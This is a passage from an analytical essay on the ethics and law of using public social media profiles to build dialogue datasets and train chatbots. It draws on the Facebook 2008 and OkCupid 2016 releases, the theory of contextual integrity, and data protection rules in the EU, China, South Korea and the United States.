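The conclusion covers only collecting the data, so a builder who also publishes a copy or trains a chatbot on it needs a further argument. Researchers have nevertheless used the same reasoning to defend releasing profile data from Facebook and the dating site OkCupid.

### The Facebook dataset of 2008

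In March 2006 a team of sociologists began saving the Facebook profiles of a first-year class of 1,640 students at a college it did not name. Facebook and the college had given permission, but nobody asked the students. The team called the project "Tastes, Ties, and Time" and repeated the collection each year until 2009. It also obtained the college's housing records to compare friendships on Facebook with where students lived.

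The team released the first year's data on 25 September 2008, after replacing names with numbers and deleting email addresses and phone numbers. Other researchers had to apply for access and agree not to identify anyone. The team had also turned the students' cultural tastes into codes. It planned to withhold the key until 2011 because it thought a person's tastes could identify them, like a fingerprint.

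In *But the data is already public*, Zimmer (2010) describes working out within days that the college was Harvard. Zimmer used only public comments about the project and a codebook that anyone could download, not the dataset itself. The size of the class and a mention of New England narrowed the candidates to seven private colleges. The codebook listed a combination of majors that only Harvard offered, and in a recorded talk the project's leader, Jason Kaufman, had described Harvard's unusual way of assigning student housing.

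Knowing the college makes individual students much easier to find. The codebook showed one student each from Montana, Wyoming and three other states, and one each of several nationalities. If a local newspaper had written about the Montana student who got into Harvard, a reader with the dataset could have looked up that student's political views. Zimmer did not try to name anyone, so the number of students at risk is unknown.

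Kaufman replied that the dataset contained almost nothing that wasn't already on Facebook. He also compared the project to sitting in a public square and taking notes on the people there, which doesn't require anyone's consent. The team stopped approving requests for the data within two weeks of the release, and the dataset was still offline in May 2010.

### The OkCupid release of 2016

In May 2016 two Danish master's students, Emil Kirkegaard and Julius Bjerrekær, published data on nearly 70,000 OkCupid users, which a program had collected between November 2014 and March 2015. The data included usernames, ages, locations and answers to the site's questions, some of them about drugs and sex. *Researchers Caused an Uproar By Publishing Data From 70,000 OkCupid Users* (Hackett, 2016) quotes the students' claim in a draft paper that releasing the data "merely presents it in a more useful form".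 When asked whether the students had anonymized the data, Kirkegaard replied, "No. Data is already public", according to *Wired Editorial* (Zimmer, 2016).

Anyone could find many of the OKCupid profiles through Google, but visitors could see a user's answer to a question only if they logged in and had answered the same question. In *FAQ about the OKCupid dataset*, Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær (2016) acknowledge this but still regard the answers as public. They point out that accounts were free, that the site's terms warned users that their information might become public, and that users could have marked any answer as private. They compare the release to photographing people in an ordinary pub.

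The Open Science Framework, which hosted the files, removed them within days. Kirkegaard attributed the removal to a copyright claim by OkCupid, but the director of the organization that runs the framework said staff had already decided to remove the user data after their own review, according to Retraction Watch's *Publicly available data on thousands of OkCupid users pulled over copyright claim* (2016). People had downloaded the dataset more than 500 times before it was removed, according to Privacy International's *Researchers release a dataset of 70,000 users' OkCupid profiles*.

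Markham (2016), in *OkCupid data release fiasco*, reported that copies of the dataset were circulating in other forms. A later study, *Intelligence and Religiosity among Dating Site Users*, used the dataset. Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær report that the Danish data protection agency questioned Kirkegaard but dropped the case in July 2017.

### What people chose when they posted

OkCupid's users could hide any answer and mostly didn't. But they were choosing whether to show an answer to other members who had answered the same question, a much smaller audience than everyone who might download a file.

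People also can't agree to a use they haven't heard of. Fiesler and Proferes found in 2018 that few of the Twitter users they surveyed knew that researchers could use public tweets, and most thought researchers should need consent. For AI training, noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025) reports a survey of 1,000 people in Germany who use services from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta had recently begun training AI on its European users' data. Of those surveyed, 27% had not heard of the plan and only 7% wanted Meta to use their data this way.

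noyb is a privacy group that campaigns against Meta's plan, and many people who don't actively want something may not mind it, so the survey doesn't show that 93% objected. The 27% is more telling, because Meta had sent notifications and the plan had received wide press coverage. PersonalDialog's speakers, as far as Zheng and colleagues report, received no notice at all.

The premise is even weaker for older posts. When Meta planned to train AI on everything its adult users had ever posted publicly, Norway's consumer council, Forbrukerrådet (2025), objected that people who posted years earlier could not reasonably have expected this. The same is true of a Weibo user who chose an interest tag before 2019. PersonalDialog also accepts speakers as young as eight, who can hardly have made an informed decision to publish.

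Social Science Space's *On the ethics of Facebook and drawing the right conclusions* (2014) presents the opposing view that people join Facebook voluntarily and give up some privacy for the benefits, as they might with a supermarket loyalty card. This fairly describes the bargain between a user and a platform. It is a weaker justification for an outsider copying the data, because the user made no bargain with that person and gets nothing in return.

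### Why being able to read something is not the whole of access

In both cases, some of the information was not open to everyone. The Facebook team used research assistants at the same university as the students, and Facebook users could limit their profiles to their own university's network. Zimmer points out that the assistants could therefore have copied profiles that students had hidden from anyone outside that network. The team warned in its codebook that whether a profile counted as public depended on which assistant was looking.

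**Practical obscurity**, the effort it takes to find and combine scattered facts, may give some protection even to information that is open to everyone. The US Supreme Court used the phrase in 1989, when it let the FBI withhold a summary of a man's criminal record even though the separate entries might be public in courthouses around the country. Anyone who wanted them would have had to visit each courthouse and search its files.

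PersonalDialog removes this kind of protection. Reading the Weibo profiles of all 8.47 million speakers at one a minute, without stopping, would take about 16 years, but someone with the dataset can search them all in seconds. Language models have also made it much easier to link the results to a name.

Kaufman's comparison to a public square has the same weakness. Zimmer notes that an observer in a square sees only whoever happens to be there and can't tell their politics or home state by looking. The Facebook team had a list of the whole class and collected those details every year.

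### What a joined profile reveals

**Aggregation** means combining pieces of information so that they reveal more together than separately. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) retells an example by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest mentions at a party that the first person who confessed to him admitted to a murder. Another guest then greets the priest and mentions having been the first to confess to him. Each remark is harmless alone, but anyone who hears both knows that the guest is a murderer.

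Social media posts can combine in the same way. A woman might post that she works nights on Tuesdays, share a photo of the view from her balcony a month later, and then complain that her flatmate has moved out. Somebody who collects all three posts can work out which flat is empty on Tuesday nights.

Kaufman asked why hackers would bother with the dataset when they could get the same information from Facebook. The dataset included housing records that came from the university, not Facebook, and it let a reader pick out the only student from Wyoming without knowing a name to search for. Hackers could often have used Facebook instead if they wanted a single fact about a single student.

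Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær partly concede that collection can add harm. They say they left out profile pictures, which anyone could find through Google, partly because face recognition software might link every user to a Facebook account. The dataset did include usernames, which carry a similar risk because people often use the same one on several sites. Scott Weingart, a digital humanities specialist quoted by Hackett, guessed on Twitter, without testing it, that more than 10,000 of the users would be easy to identify.

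A copy also lasts longer than the page it came from. Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær reply that the Internet Archive already preserves old web pages. But the archive doesn't necessarily have every page, and it couldn't have collected answers that only logged-in members could see.

Zimmer also argues that privacy matters even when nobody suffers a concrete harm. In his view, taking people's information out of the setting where they shared it and putting it in a database is an affront to their dignity, even if nobody misuses it. Readers who find this argument too abstract can still accept that aggregation creates practical risks.

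### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed **contextual integrity** to explain why people object to some uses of information that others can already see. According to this theory, privacy is respected when the flow of information follows the norms of the setting where it was shared. A patient who describes symptoms to a doctor, for instance, doesn't expect the doctor to tell an employer.

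Nissenbaum describes each flow with five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information moves. Those terms might be consent, confidentiality or payment. Here is what happens to an interest tag on Weibo when it enters PersonalDialog:

| Parameter | On the profile page | In the dataset |
|---|---|---|
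| Subject | A Weibo user | The same user |
| Sender | The user | The dataset's builders |
| Recipient | People who visit the page | Researchers, and anyone who downloads the Hugging Face version |
| Type of information | An interest | A training label, joined to other traits and to conversations |
| Terms of transfer | The user can change or delete the tag | The user isn't told and can't withdraw it |

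Only the person the tag describes stays the same. The "already public" argument covers only who could see the tag before and after, not the other changes. The OkCupid release also changed the terms on which answers were shared. Members could see someone's answer only after answering the same question themselves, so both had something at stake, while people who downloaded the file revealed nothing about themselves.

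Breaking an established norm counts against a new flow of information, but the flow may still be justified because some new flows do a lot of good. Nissenbaum next compares the interests of everyone affected, then considers ethical and political values such as freedom and fairness, and finally the purposes of the setting. For example, patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors, which defeats the purpose of medicine. But the same reasoning can justify sharing a patient's details without their consent if doing so helps stop an epidemic.

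The main benefit of collecting Weibo users' interest tags would be better chatbots, although the chatbot that Zheng and colleagues built didn't use them. The main risk is that a rare tag can single out its owner. If users expected collectors to take their tags, some would stop adding them, making it harder for people on Weibo to find others who share their interests. A study of regional slang that used only province and wording would be much easier to justify.

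Nissenbaum has also become more sympathetic to adding a sixth parameter, the use of the information. This would help in judging chatbot training, because the same university might use the same posts to study slang or to build an artificial companion.

### Whether the norms are too vague

Critics doubt that anyone can say what a social network's norms are, and even specialists hold different views. Savage Minds' *Mining Twitter and Informed Consent* (2010) reproduces an argument among researchers in which Zimmer considered tweets private and thought using them required consent, while others disagreed.

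Researchers measure privacy norms by writing short scenarios that differ in one detail, such as the recipient, and asking people how acceptable each one is. Nissenbaum cites two large studies of this kind, in which people's answers depended on all five parameters and people interpreted a scenario in different ways if one was missing. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) describes an experiment on how content, purpose and consent affected 300 American ChatGPT users' concerns about chatbot data.

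Surveys can measure what people expect, but not whether their expectations are right. Nissenbaum concedes that some norms may survive only because they suit powerful people, and that many new practices have no earlier equivalent to compare them with. Her theory is therefore more useful for identifying what has changed than for judging whether the change is acceptable.

### The case for open data

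Public social data lets researchers study things that surveys can't easily measure. The Facebook project covered nearly a whole class for four years and didn't depend on students remembering who their friends were. Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær add that publishing a dataset lets anyone check the results, whereas researchers who promise to share data on request often don't.

A dataset can have stronger safeguards and still keep much of this value. Kim and Escobedo-Land published a different OkCupid dataset, which covered 59,946 users and left out usernames. They had permission from the company but not from the users. They later removed locations, added random noise to ages and separated the users' essays from their profiles. People can still use the dataset to study how height relates to sex, for example, but not where anyone lives.

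A builder also can't realistically ask 8.47 million people for permission. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) point out in *Opting In?* that those who agree may be unusual, which would bias the data. But the difficulty of asking people doesn't show that they would agree. It is a reason to collect data on fewer people and record broader traits, which would reduce the risk to people who were never asked.

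A ban on collecting public posts would also favour the platforms, which already have the posts. Max Schrems, noyb's chairman, complains that Meta's plan gives it an advantage over AI companies without such data, and a ban on outside collection would increase that advantage. Redact's *Reddit sells your posts to train AI* reports that Reddit sued several companies that had taken its content from search results, and that this was followed in July 2026 by a privacy policy naming AI companies among those Reddit shares information with. Redact sells tools for deleting posts, so it has an interest in alarming Reddit's users.

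Platforms don't always protect their users better than outsiders do. In 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that OkCupid had violated its own privacy policy by giving an outside company nearly three million users' photos, along with location data, and had set no limits on their use. OkCupid's founders had invested in that company. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) identifies the company as Clarifai, a face recognition firm, and dates the transfer to 2014, two years before OkCupid objected to the students' release.

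These cases are a good reason to hold platforms to the same standard as outsiders, but not to let outsiders collect what they like.

### Notice, opt-out and consent

Even if people should have a say in how their data is used, that say could take different forms. Notice means telling people about a use, an opt-out lets them refuse it, and consent means leaving their data out unless they agree.

Notice doesn't help people who don't see it. In noyb's survey, only 40% of Instagram users remembered Meta's in-app notification, and 39% of Facebook users remembered its email. Among people aged 16 to 30, just 21% remembered Meta informing them. Even people who read the notice gain little from it unless they can refuse.

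An opt-out helps only people who know about it and can complete the process. The security company Surfshark counted 19 actions to request an opt-out on TikTok and eight each on Facebook and Instagram, according to *Surfshark Report Raises Concerns Over Difficulty of Opting Out of AI Training* (2026). Surfshark (2026) could not readily find an opt-out option in the Reddit or Discord app. One user quoted in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) complained that a platform wanted screenshots proving that its AI models had the user's personal information.

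Opting out can come too late to affect models that are already trained, Hamburg's data protection authority warns in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025). Platforms can also stop people from deleting their posts. ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit* reports that Stack Overflow, a site for programmers' questions, suspended some users' accounts when they tried to delete their posts after it made a deal with OpenAI.

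Some platforms opt their users out of AI training by default. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) calls this "delegated consent" and finds that one platform's default accounted for about three quarters of the opt-outs on lists of Czech and Slovak websites. Such a default protects people who would never have changed the setting, but it is little evidence of what they wanted, and the platform could reverse it just as easily.

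An opt-out rule includes people who don't know there is anything to refuse. In a group like the one noyb surveyed, that would be 270 in every 1,000. A consent rule would exclude them, but it would also exclude people who wouldn't have minded, and a chatbot trained on the remaining people's data might represent some groups poorly.

Even people who agree may not understand what they are agreeing to. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes an "autonomy trap", in which people who consent to AI training help build systems whose predictions later limit their own options. Companies can also withhold features from people who refuse. Another user in *Move Fast and Mend Things* reported having to let a provider train on all their emails to get one feature.

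One speaker's consent doesn't cover the other speaker, whose traits may show in both sides of the conversation. A builder who needed both speakers to agree would lose most of the data. If half of all speakers agreed, independently of one another, the builder could keep a quarter of two-person conversations. If 7% agreed, the builder could keep about one in 200.

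## What data protection law requires

A company that repeated the PersonalDialog project today, with the same fields and the same public release, would probably break the law in the European Union, China and South Korea, but would face few legal obstacles in most of the United States. It might be able to build a more limited dataset in the first three places if it recorded traits in broader categories, left out children, let people refuse to be included, and did not offer the data for open download.

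| Place | When a company may use adults' public posts without consent | Children | Sensitive details, such as health or religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | If the users' interests don't outweigh its own | Their interests carry extra weight | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
| China | Within a "reasonable scope", unless the user refuses | Under 14, a parent must consent | Separate consent and a strict need |
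| South Korea | If its interest clearly outweighs the users' | Under 14, a parent gives any consent the law requires | Separate consent or specific legal authority |
| California | Usually, because the privacy law exempts public information | A federal rule protects under-13s on services that collect data from them | Usually exempt if public |

More than one of these laws can apply at once. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a company established in the EU regardless of where the people in its data live. China's Personal Information Protection Law covers foreign companies that analyse the behaviour of people in China. A firm in Berlin that collected Weibo profiles would therefore have to comply with both.

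### When a record counts as personal data in the EU

The GDPR applies only to personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person is identifiable if someone could pick them out by "means reasonably likely to be used", considering the cost, time and available technology. Data that can't identify anyone by such means is anonymous, and the GDPR doesn't restrict its use.

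The EU's Court of Justice clarified the test in a case about a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles such failures, had invited shareholders and creditors to comment on a decision about compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and several of the writers complained that nobody had told them. The court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), sets out three findings that matter for dialogue data.

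The court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expressed it. Most social media posts would easily pass this part of the test, so the remaining question is whether anyone can identify the writer. The court also held that coded data isn't personal data for everyone in every case. If Deloitte had no realistic way to find out who wrote a comment, the comment could be anonymous for Deloitte but personal for the SRB. The SRB still had to tell commenters who would receive their comments, because that duty depends on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the comments.

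A company that collects Weibo profiles sees the usernames, so it handles personal data from the start, even if it masks the IDs later. According to *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, a post on the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy, anonymizing data for a new purpose needs its own legal basis.

It is less clear how the law applies to someone who downloads the finished dataset. Mondaq's *It's Nothing Personal* suggests that the SRB ruling may help AI developers, since some coded data may fall outside the GDPR when the recipient can't identify anyone. This would help a developer using PersonalDialog much less than one who receives masked hospital records, because anyone with PersonalDialog can search Weibo for a speaker's exact words.

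The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) applied the ruling in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, issued for consultation in July 2026. It advises builders to judge anonymity from the position of every intended recipient of the data. It cites an earlier case about an EU press release, in which the court considered what investigative journalists could discover, because journalists were the intended readers. By the same reasoning, the builder of an open dataset has to consider what downloaders who are good at finding people could discover.

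A contract that forbids re-identification, like the one Zheng and colleagues required, can help a builder's case. According to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation*, the EDPB presumes that people obey the law but drops this presumption if there is concrete evidence of a risk that they won't, such as weak enforcement or having more to gain than to lose from breaking the law. PersonalDialog's builders would have trouble relying on the presumption, since the files are also available without a contract.

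### Whether cheap re-identification makes all text personal

Since the test depends on cost and technology, an anonymous file can become personal data as re-identification attacks improve. Search agents have already made these attacks much cheaper, and the EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost further, according to LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026) reports that the EDPB recommends that builders reassess anonymized datasets periodically.

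Critics object that this turns data protection law into a "law of everything", a phrase the legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova used in 2018. If a model can name the writers of many unsigned comments, almost any paragraph might be personal data for anyone with access to the model. A company couldn't store a page of forum posts without taking on duties to people it doesn't want to identify. Critics also worry that nobody may follow or enforce a law that covers all text.

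The legal test has limits that answer part of this objection. Whether text is personal depends on who holds it, so the same text can be personal for one company and anonymous for another. It also depends on how well an attack works. The EDPB asks whether the attack's answer is precise and reliable enough for someone to distinguish the person and treat them differently. An attack that guesses correctly 28% of the time might not meet that standard, while one that is right 90% of the time probably would. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that data failing one of the EDPB's three criteria needs further analysis but isn't automatically personal.

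These limits do little to help a small developer, who can't easily measure how identifiable a million comments are and will have to assume they are personal data. The objection is therefore right about the practical result for large collections of raw text. It is weaker as a defence of PersonalDialog, whose builders collected the posts along with the writers' ages and locations and knew which accounts they came from.

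### Legitimate interest and its three steps

A company needs one of the GDPR's legal grounds to handle personal data. Developers usually rely on "legitimate interest" because, as the law firm SKW Schwarz notes, consent is practically impossible to get when collecting data on a large scale from other people's websites. The EDPB describes three steps for relying on this ground in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The company has to identify a lawful, specific and real interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and show that the users' interests and rights don't override it.

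PersonalDialog would pass the first step, because the EDPB gives the development of a conversational agent as an example of a legitimate interest.

The second step is much harder to meet, because the company has to use a less intrusive method if one would work. Zheng and colleagues' own chatbot needed only gender and broad groups for age and location, so a company building the same chatbot couldn't justify collecting exact ages, interest tags and self-descriptions. It would also have to explain why it couldn't use invented speakers instead. In *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another consultation draft, the EDPB lists synthetic data among the options to consider before collecting anything.

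The third step depends partly on what users could reasonably expect. The EDPB's factors include whether the data was public, whether the user had any relationship with the company, what privacy settings the site offered, and whether people know their data is online. PersonalDialog's speakers had posted publicly but had no connection with the dataset's builders. The law firm Pinsent Masons warns that developers can't justify scraping only on the grounds that the content was public. The GDPR also gives particular weight to the interests of children, and PersonalDialog accepts speakers from the age of eight.

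A company can improve its legal position by reducing privacy risks. The EDPB's suggestions include excluding some kinds of site, making it easier for people to exercise their rights, and pseudonymizing the data. Its draft also recommends excluding sites aimed at minors and sites that block scrapers, according to IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*.

The company must also tell people what it is doing. It can skip individual notices if they would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* notes that it must assess this for each dataset. It would then have to publish the details, with as full a list of sources as possible, on its own website, where few Weibo users would see them.

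Universities have more freedom, because the GDPR relaxes several duties for scientific research with suitable safeguards. The EDPB's scraping draft covers only private organizations.

### Sensitive details that people posted themselves

The GDPR bans the processing of data that reveals health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other matters, unless an exception applies. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that the ban also covers sensitive facts that someone could infer from other data. A set of 56.25 million utterances is bound to include many about illness or faith.

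One exception is for data that a person has "manifestly made public". In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the court read this narrowly. Users must have clearly chosen, with full knowledge, to make the information available to an unlimited number of people, for example through a site's settings. A religious interest tag on an open Weibo profile might qualify, but a friend's reply asking about the user's chemotherapy wouldn't, because the user didn't write it.

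The court added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban applies to the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. A strict reading of this would make any large scrape unlawful.

The EDPB suggests that developers might be able to rely on *GC and Others*, a 2019 case about search engines, which also index sensitive pages unintentionally. The court held that the ban applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The same reasoning might apply to sensitive details that a developer collected by accident, provided it takes steps to keep them out of the data and to stop them from spreading. The EDPB wants each case analysed separately. A developer that keeps every interest tag shared by at least ten people would find it hard to argue that it collected the sensitive ones by accident.

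### When a trained model is anonymous

If a chatbot's weights count as personal data, the company needs a legal ground to run it as well as to train it. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, because its weights contain no records of individuals. The European Data Protection Board rejected this as a general rule later that year. It said that a model's weights can retain personal information in mathematical form, and that regulators have to judge each model separately.

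Under the EDPB's opinion, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract a person's data from it by reasonable means, or that a query would produce that data, even by accident. This must hold for every person in the training data, and the company has to document it, for instance with the results of attacks on the model. A model built to provide facts about particular people in its training data can never count as anonymous.

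The chatbot that Zheng and colleagues trained on PersonalDialog might pass, because it has no separate vector for each speaker. The 2016 network trained on Twitter does have these vectors, so it would be less likely to pass. A general-purpose model that can identify the writer of an unsigned comment seems to fail for that writer.

The result also determines what happens after unlawful training. If the model still contains personal data, regulators decide case by case whether the developer may keep using it. Another company that adopts the model has to check where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. If the model is truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the unlawful training doesn't make its later use unlawful, although a regulator can still punish the developer for how it collected the data.

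### The decisions on Meta and OpenAI

European authorities have examined Meta more closely than any other company over this kind of training. In 2024, Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts at the request of Ireland's data protection commission, its main EU regulator. The commission let the plan proceed in May 2025, without declaring the training lawful, after Meta made its notices clearer and its objection form easier to use and added measures to remove identifying details. It also asked Meta to report later that year on how well the safeguards worked.

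A German consumer association then asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta's training, and on 23 May 2025 the court refused. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest, that no less intrusive method would have been as effective, and that the users' interests didn't override Meta's. It counted in Meta's favour that search engines could already find the posts and that users could object or make their posts private. The court also accepted that sensitive details among the posts didn't make the training unlawful. The ruling was interim and based on a quick review of the evidence.

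Meta could notify its users and give them a form. A company that scraped Weibo would have no relationship with the users and no simple way to reach them, so the ruling gives it only limited support.

In late 2024, Italy's data protection regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a proper legal basis. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, so the case provides no firm precedent against training on public text.

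### Proposed changes to EU law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would no longer count as personal data for an organization that couldn't itself identify the person, and the GDPR would state explicitly that legitimate interest can justify AI training. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor objected that the new definition went further than the court's rulings and might encourage companies to look for loopholes.

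The member states deleted both changes in their May 2026 draft, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported. But the Council, which represents the member states, restored the AI rule in the position it announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, confirms that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data.

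Another article contains part of the rejected definition. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that coded data would not be personal for a recipient who can't identify the people in it, but would become personal again if that recipient passed it to someone who can. The text would also permit the accidental inclusion of sensitive data in training data, but a company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs.

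Critics and supporters read the AI rule differently. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" for AI companies* that the rule would automatically make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful, including posts that people wrote decades ago. It considers the promised safeguards empty because the rights they mention already exist. KIberblick concludes that companies would still have to weigh users' interests, because the legal ground the rule refers to requires it. If KIberblick is right, the change would mostly confirm what the Cologne court accepted. A court would probably have to settle the question.

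None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and the European Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Until the institutions agree, companies must follow the current GDPR.

### China

PersonalDialog predates China's Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021. The law has no general ground for processing like legitimate interest, but Article 27 lets a company process information that people have disclosed themselves, within a "reasonable scope", unless they clearly refuse. If the processing would have a major effect on someone's rights and interests, the company needs that person's consent.

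The law doesn't define "reasonable scope". Training a chatbot on broad traits and ordinary chat might fall within it. Building searchable profiles of 8.47 million people is harder to defend. Publishing them is also a problem because Article 25 requires a company to get separate consent before disclosing the personal information it handles, and makes no exception for information that was already public. Putting the files on a foreign site would probably also count as exporting the data. Under rules from 2024, a company that exports the data of more than a million people in a year generally has to pass a government security assessment.

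The rules for children are stricter. The law treats all personal information about anyone under 14 as sensitive, and Article 31 requires the consent of a parent or guardian, again with no exception for what the child posted publicly. PersonalDialog's age field marks the speakers aged 8 to 13, so its builders could not claim they didn't know the data included children. If these speakers made up 1% of the total, a company would need consent from the parents of about 85,000 children. The company could avoid this by deleting their records, but children who gave a false age would remain.

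Chinese law would still cover the data after masking. It counts information as anonymous only if nobody can identify the person or reverse the process, and that standard is hard to meet for posts that are still online.

A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must also follow China's 2023 generative AI rules, which require consent or another legal ground for using personal information in training data. These rules exempt research that doesn't lead to a public service. Training on Weibo data may also require Weibo's permission. In 2016 a Beijing court ruled for Weibo against Maimai, a networking app that had taken Weibo users' education and job details, and held that such sharing needed authorization from both the platform and the users.

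### South Korea

In 2016, South Korea's Supreme Court ruled on a law professor's suit against a company that had sold access to details published on his university's website. The court found that people who publish information can be assumed to accept the range of uses that publishing it implies, so the company didn't need separate consent.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, which fined the maker of the Iruda chatbot, issued guidance on public data for AI in July 2024. It allows developers to rely on legitimate interest, using a three-step test like the EU's. The last step is stricter under Korean law, because the company's interest must *clearly* outweigh the person's rights. The guidance suggests safeguards such as checking the data's sources, filtering the model's outputs and describing the collection in a privacy policy, and developers can choose the combination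 that suits them.

Sensitive information is a bigger obstacle in Korea than in the EU. The Korean statute requires separate consent or specific legal authority to process it, with no exception for facts that people have made public themselves. A company would have to filter out posts about health, beliefs or sex life and accept the risk from any posts the filter missed.

Korean law also lets companies use pseudonymized data for scientific research without consent, and it forbids anyone to re-identify the people in it. In the Iruda case, the Seoul court rejected the argument that this exception covered a dialogue dataset.

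### The United States

About twenty US states have general privacy laws, and these usually exempt "publicly available information". In California, the term includes anything a business reasonably believes a person made available to the general public. It also includes information passed on by someone else, if the person it describes hadn't restricted it to a specific audience. The definition covers an open profile page but not posts visible only to friends, and it is doubtful whether it covers OkCupid answers that only certain members could see.

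The exemption covers the traits and posts but may not cover what a company infers from them. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that an inference used to build a profile of someone is personal information, even if the company drew it from public sources. A company that filled PersonalDialog's blank fields with predicted ages could therefore lose the exemption for those predictions. California also amended its law, from January 2025, to clarify that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it. Neither rule affects most academic builders, because the law applies only to businesses above a certain size.

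US federal law does not restrict most uses of public profiles to train AI. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, as it did when OkCupid broke promises to its users, but a scraper has usually made no promises to the users. The federal children's privacy rule requires parental consent before an online service collects data from a child under 13, but it applies mainly to services that are aimed at children or know that a user is a child, and it may not cover an outsider who copies a page. Amendments with an April 2026 compliance deadline require separate parental consent before a service gives children's data to another company to train AI.

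In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state's privacy law, which stays in force unless Congress or a court overrides it.

### Objecting, erasing and deleting models

Under the GDPR, people can object to processing based on legitimate interest if their reasons relate to their own situation. The dataset's builder then has to stop processing their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. People can also ask for erasure, and the builder has to pass the request on to everyone who received the data, if that is feasible. A builder can do this when signed contracts identify the recipients, but not when it offers the data as an open download.

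Masking makes these rights harder to use. If a builder has deleted the usernames and can no longer tell which records belong to someone, the GDPR doesn't require it to collect more data to find out. The person can supply the missing information, for instance by quoting one of their posts.

Chinese law also gives people a right to deletion, and if deletion is technically difficult, the company must stop all processing except storage and security measures. California's right is narrower. It covers only information that a business collected from the person, so it wouldn't apply to a scraped profile even without the exemption for public data.

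Erasure is hardest after training. According to Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), the EDPB concedes that models can't easily unlearn what they have learned, but its requirements don't always reflect this.

Regulators can go further and order a company to destroy the model. The EDPB lists this among the measures European authorities can take when lesser ones are not enough. The FTC has ordered it several times. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete face recognition models trained on users' pictures. In 2022 it made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms built with data from a diet app it had offered to children as young as eight without proper parental consent. In 2025 South Korea's regulator ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a scoring model based on data that Kakao Pay had sent it without users' consent.

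All three companies had used data from their customers, who hadn't made it public. The orders are therefore weak evidence that a regulator would order a company to delete a chatbot trained on public posts. Such orders also work best when one company holds the only copy of a model.
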